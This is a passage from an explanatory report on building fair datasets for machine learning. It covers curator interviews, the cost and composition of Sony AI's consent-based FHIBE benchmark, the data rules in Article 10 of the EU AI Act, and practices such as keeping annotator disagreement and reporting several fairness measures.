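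Missing data often left curators with broad categories. P2 wanted categories to be as fine as possible, but lacked the data and time. P18 used "Asia" as a category despite knowing that it covered very different places. P18 also found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States, but had trouble finding any from the Middle East or Africa. With categories that broad, a set of 500 American and 500 Asian photographs looks balanced even if 480 of the Asian ones come from India and Japan. P12 noticed that many pictures of stoves on the web come from shops, so the stoves look clean and new, a bias that no country label would reveal.

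Curators also disagreed about dataset size. P26 preferred small datasets for particular uses, while P13 doubted that anyone would train a model on a fair dataset unless it was very large. P12 and P13 moved towards small datasets for testing models. A test set can only reveal unfairness, which someone still has to correct, but it is a sensible use of a limited budget. Testing a model on 500 images from a group can measure its accuracy on that group to within a few percentage points, whereas 500 images add little to a training set of billions.

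P1 questioned whether balance was the right goal, since a model trained on balanced data has to work in an unbalanced world. The objection is stronger against some kinds of balancing than others. Equal group shares do no harm in a test set if the developer weights the results to match the population. Equalising base rates is riskier, as the balanced medical records showed.

### Composition, process and release

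Zhao and colleagues sorted the curators' ideas of fairness into three dimensions. Composition concerns the diversity of the data. Process concerns fair pay for the people who supply and label the data, and recognition for those who curate it. Release concerns whether the finished dataset is transparent and open to others. A collection of pictures scraped from the web can do well on composition and release but fail on process, because nobody asked or paid the people in them.

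Getting consent limits how large a dataset can be. P18 pointed out that nobody could find and ask every person in a billion photographs of faces. Paying contributors fairly also limits size, especially when a curator wants people from places that are hard to reach. P12 said that recruiting in very small regions costs more, and that some contributors might first need a smartphone.

Suppose a curator has $10,000, and a photograph costs $5 in one region and $20 in another. The curator can buy 2,000 photographs from the cheaper region or 400 from each. Paying every contributor $5 more would shrink the balanced set from 800 photographs to 570. A larger budget would restore its size, but the set would still leave out people who refuse to take part.

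Releasing a dataset openly can conflict with keeping its composition stable over time. Some curators publish only links to images to avoid infringing copyright, and links break. If a dataset has 500 photographs from each of two regions and loses 10% of the links from one and 40% from the other, the second region's share falls from 50% to 40% without anyone changing the dataset. P8 suggested automatic checks for dead links, and Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping spare images that match the originals. French privacy rules prevented P5 from releasing a clinical dataset.

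Curators can't always get the information they need to judge whether the process of making a dataset is fair. P12 believed that the company supplying their data paid its workers fairly but couldn't get the exact figures, which the company kept confidential. P2 wanted annotators (the people who label data) with varied backgrounds, but in some countries it may be illegal to ask about those backgrounds.

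### What the interviews can support

Of the 30 curators, 27 worked in North America or Europe, with one each in Latin America and the Caribbean, western Africa and southern Asia. All of them had built a dataset they considered fair, so the study can't show why other people gave up or never tried. The researchers relied on the curators' own accounts and did not measure how fair the datasets were. The interviews are good evidence that these difficulties occur, but not of how common they are.

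*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) found many of the same problems in a different sample. In 2022, Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 people behind well-known datasets, including Common Crawl and LAION, two huge collections of web data. They looked for influential datasets rather than fair ones, and their participants worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, elsewhere in Europe and Australia. Participants in both studies complained of scarce money and the low status of data work. One of Orr and Crawford's participants said there were no real guidelines. Zhao and colleagues think guidance exists but many curators haven't seen it, partly because researchers publish it outside the main machine-learning conferences.

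Because Orr and Crawford let participants be named, the case of the IKEA Assembly dataset is unusually clear. Its creators filmed people putting furniture together in five settings, varying the furniture and the people within each so that a model couldn't guess the action from the background. They had less success varying gender. Most of their actors were computer science students, only a quarter were women, and the team couldn't afford to keep recruiting.

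An off-the-shelf program for detecting body positions then performed worse on the women than on the men. The program had already been trained on other data, so the shortage of women in the IKEA data is unlikely to have caused this gap, although Orr and Crawford present it as a consequence of the dataset's imbalance. The team suspected that the program's training data lacked some of the clothing the women wore, such as headscarves. The shortage of women in the IKEA data does make the size of the gap harder to measure.

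Zhao and colleagues direct most of their recommendations at institutions. They want conferences to reward work on datasets, funders to pay for maintenance, and researchers to pay data workers at least the local minimum wage. They also call for plain legal guidance and better ways to track who uses a dataset. These proposals address the complaints in the interviews, but the study did not test any of them.

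### A dataset built with consent

Four of the researchers behind those interviews also helped build a dataset that puts many of these ideas into practice. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI created to test whether computer vision works equally well for different people. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas.

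Everyone in the photographs signed a consent form designed to comply with European data protection law. Wherever they live, they can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony AI promises to replace withdrawn pictures with similar ones as far as possible. The companies that recruited participants had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that minimum. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as license plates, and checked the results by hand.

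Meeting these standards was expensive. The team bought 28,703 photographs for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on checks, legal services and a data platform. The total was about $74 per published photograph, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. GeoDE, a collection of pictures without people, cost $1.08 per image. At $10.75 each, a billion photographs would cost $10.75 billion, so this approach can produce a test set but not the training data for a large model.

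The team removed 5,855 photographs, a fifth of those collected, for problems with consent or copyright forms alone. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the sender might not be the person in the picture. These suspicious pictures more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Xiang and colleagues think the payment rules may have contributed, since pay was higher in rich countries and for people who were hard to recruit, which gave cheats a reason to pose as people from those groups. Removing the pictures protected consent but also changed the mix of people in the dataset.

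The published mix is far from even. The next table compares it with estimates for MIAP, an older dataset that researchers also use for fairness tests.

| Region | FHIBE | MIAP |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 1.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| North America | 6.0% | 42.8% |
| Representation bias, if the target is equal shares | 0.25 | 0.23 |

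By this measure, the two collections are about equally biased, in nearly opposite directions. FHIBE's shares make sense for testing models on people whom other datasets leave out, but they would be a poor choice for estimating how well a model works in Europe.

### Labels, compromises and findings

Participants described themselves, because a stranger guessing someone's race or gender from a photograph may be wrong. The team asked for pronouns instead of gender identity, which can be more sensitive, and for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries. For visible features such as eye colour, a checker who disagreed could add a second label without deleting the first.

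The FHIBE team collected information on disability, pregnancy, height and weight but published only totals, so outside developers can't use the dataset to compare a model's accuracy for disabled and non-disabled people. Participants also had to pass a short English test because they needed to understand the consent form. This protected them but excluded people who didn't know English.

The photographs in FHIBE are less visually varied than those in large web collections, with people usually closer to the camera and nearer the centre. Many models performed better on FHIBE than on web pictures, probably for this reason. A model that does well on FHIBE may therefore do worse on harder scenes.

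FHIBE also has few photographs for many combinations of traits. Dividing the photographs by age group, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine photographs each. If a model is 90% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from nine independent photographs would have a standard error of ten percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the nine may show the same person. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they considered only those with at least ten people.

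In tests of models on eight tasks, such as finding faces or outlining bodies, the groups on which models performed best more often included people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry. The groups on which they performed worst more often included people who were 50 or older, had darker skin or had African ancestry. The pattern varied between models. The tests, which used pronouns to classify gender, found that one face detector did best on a group of women with Asian ancestry and another on a group of women with African ancestry.

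The detailed labels helped the team look for causes. Three face-verification models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more pictures of women.

The team also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that connect images with language. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she", as if men were the default. When the team asked BLIP-2 what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry. Both models are well behind current systems, which may behave differently.

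### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will regulate some of these choices. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*). Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible in view of the system's intended purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). The European Commission's official summary, also titled *Article 10*, omits these qualifications and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors".

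The reference to purpose helps a curator set a target distribution. For CV-sorting software, the people whose CVs it will sort are a more natural reference population than the country as a whole. But the curator must still decide whether a small group should appear in proportion to its share of applicants or have enough extra records for a reliable test.

Article 10 also requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures against any they find. Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated* that the Act never defines "bias" and that this part of it concerns the data that go into a system. Most fairness criteria concern a system's outputs, so they don't apply directly. Article 10 therefore gives a provider of the invented medical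 test no basis for choosing between equal error rates and equal predictive values.

Other rules apply to a system's outputs. The Act requires technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, but doesn't specify which metrics to use. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs become new training data. Older discrimination law may also apply to a system's decisions. It covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but an organisation can justify such a rule if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. That test depends on the facts of each case, so it can't be reduced to a single criterion either.

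Meding expects technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. Delays to those standards are one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with it. Article 10 will cover systems already on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

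The same regulation has already widened permission to use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk AI systems could use such data for this purpose. Now organisations that use those systems can too, as can providers and users of other AI systems, but only when the data are strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough.

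The safeguards protect privacy but limit openness. A company relying on this permission can't share the sensitive data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so an outside researcher who preferred another fairness criterion would have no data to check it with. FHIBE's labels can be public because its participants agreed to publication, which suggests that consent is the more promising way to build a public test set.

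### Stating the purpose and ranking the aims

Zhao and colleagues recommend that curators record which definition of fairness they chose, and report both the data they wanted and the data they got. They also suggest that curators write down their plans before collection starts, as some social scientists do for experiments. This would make it harder to pick a target afterwards that makes the dataset look good. They do not test whether this leads to fairer datasets.

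There is good indirect evidence that curators need to state a dataset's purpose. In the formula that Rolf and colleagues used to predict a model's errors, the group shares that minimise average error differ from those that help the worst-served group, so nobody can judge a dataset's shares without knowing its aim. Stating a purpose doesn't control how others use the dataset, though. P6 heard from a researcher with confusing results and discovered that the researcher was using the dataset in a way P6 had never intended. Curators usually don't know who their users are, and Zhao and colleagues suggest making people register before downloading.

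When aims conflict, a curator can rank them. In the example of street photographs from two regions, the curator would keep 1,000 images under one ranking and 40 under the other. A strict ranking can be wasteful because it gives up any amount of a lower aim for a small gain in a higher one. It is often better to set a minimum for each aim and then improve whichever matters most.

FHIBE ranked consent above size. If the team found even one of a person's photographs online, it removed all of that person's photographs, although the person might have sent them honestly. This excluded 321 images. Amsterdam offers weak evidence that a ranking can help people recognise failure. Before its pilot, the city decided which wrongful flags to equalise, and it ended the project after the gaps reappeared. A single case can't show that the ranking led the city to end the project, and the ranking didn't prevent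 the gaps.

### Recording more labels and reporting more measures

A curator who can't settle on one definition can leave the choice to the dataset's users. Suppose five people label a comment, and the two who belong to the group it mocks call it offensive. A majority vote would record the comment as harmless. If the curator keeps all five labels and notes who gave them, users can choose whether to follow the majority or the people the comment is about. P24 warned that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions", and Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement. They also suggest recording both how people describe themselves and how others see them. An auditor studying whether recruiters discriminate by appearance needs to know how others see the applicants, because a recruiter looking at a photograph doesn't know how the applicant identifies.

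FHIBE provides some evidence that labels from a single source can mislead. When different companies labelled the same pictures, they agreed on descriptive attributes only about 70% of the time. Some apparent differences between groups could therefore depend on which company did the labelling.

FHIBE provides better evidence for recording many attributes. Programs that detect people were more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin in FACET, an earlier dataset. FHIBE's labels include the positions of 33 points on the body and face, and the number of visible points helped explain one program's errors. Among pictures with many visible points, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone. A difference may still exist, because real differences are harder to detect in a smaller set of pictures. But without the extra labels, a developer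 couldn't have investigated why the two datasets gave contradictory results.

Extra labels cost money and expose more about the people described, and users still have to choose between conflicting criteria.

Reporting several measures makes the choice among them visible. The German credit model that Verma and Rubin tested passed six criteria and failed eight, so a seller could have advertised only the six. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". Publishing a fixed list of measures before testing would prevent it, and the list could be short, since many measures duplicate each other. The credit example shows that a single measure can mislead, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions when they see several.

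Using more measures and more groups also produces more false alarms. Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about nine or ten will appear even when a model treats all the groups alike. Xiang and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which for 190 tests would be about 0.03%. With this stricter threshold, the tests may miss real differences in small groups.

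### Asking the people affected

Zhao and colleagues recommend asking affected communities which definition of fairness a dataset should follow. They point to WikiBench, a system that lets Wikipedia's contributors choose, label and discuss the examples used to test AI tools for the site. WikiBench shows that a community can help build a test set, but Zhao and colleagues do not report whether the resulting tools were fairer.

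Consultation seems most useful for learning what a curator doesn't know. People in a South Asian country can explain which social divisions matter there, and people with a disability can describe errors that a developer never thought to count. FHIBE let participants write their own answers when none of the listed ones fitted, partly to improve future questions.

Consulting the people affected is less likely to settle a conflict between criteria, because they care about different errors. When participant P30 presented a definition of fairness to audiences, some people in them thought it was good and others thought it was terrible. A curator also has to decide whom to invite and how to weigh their answers.
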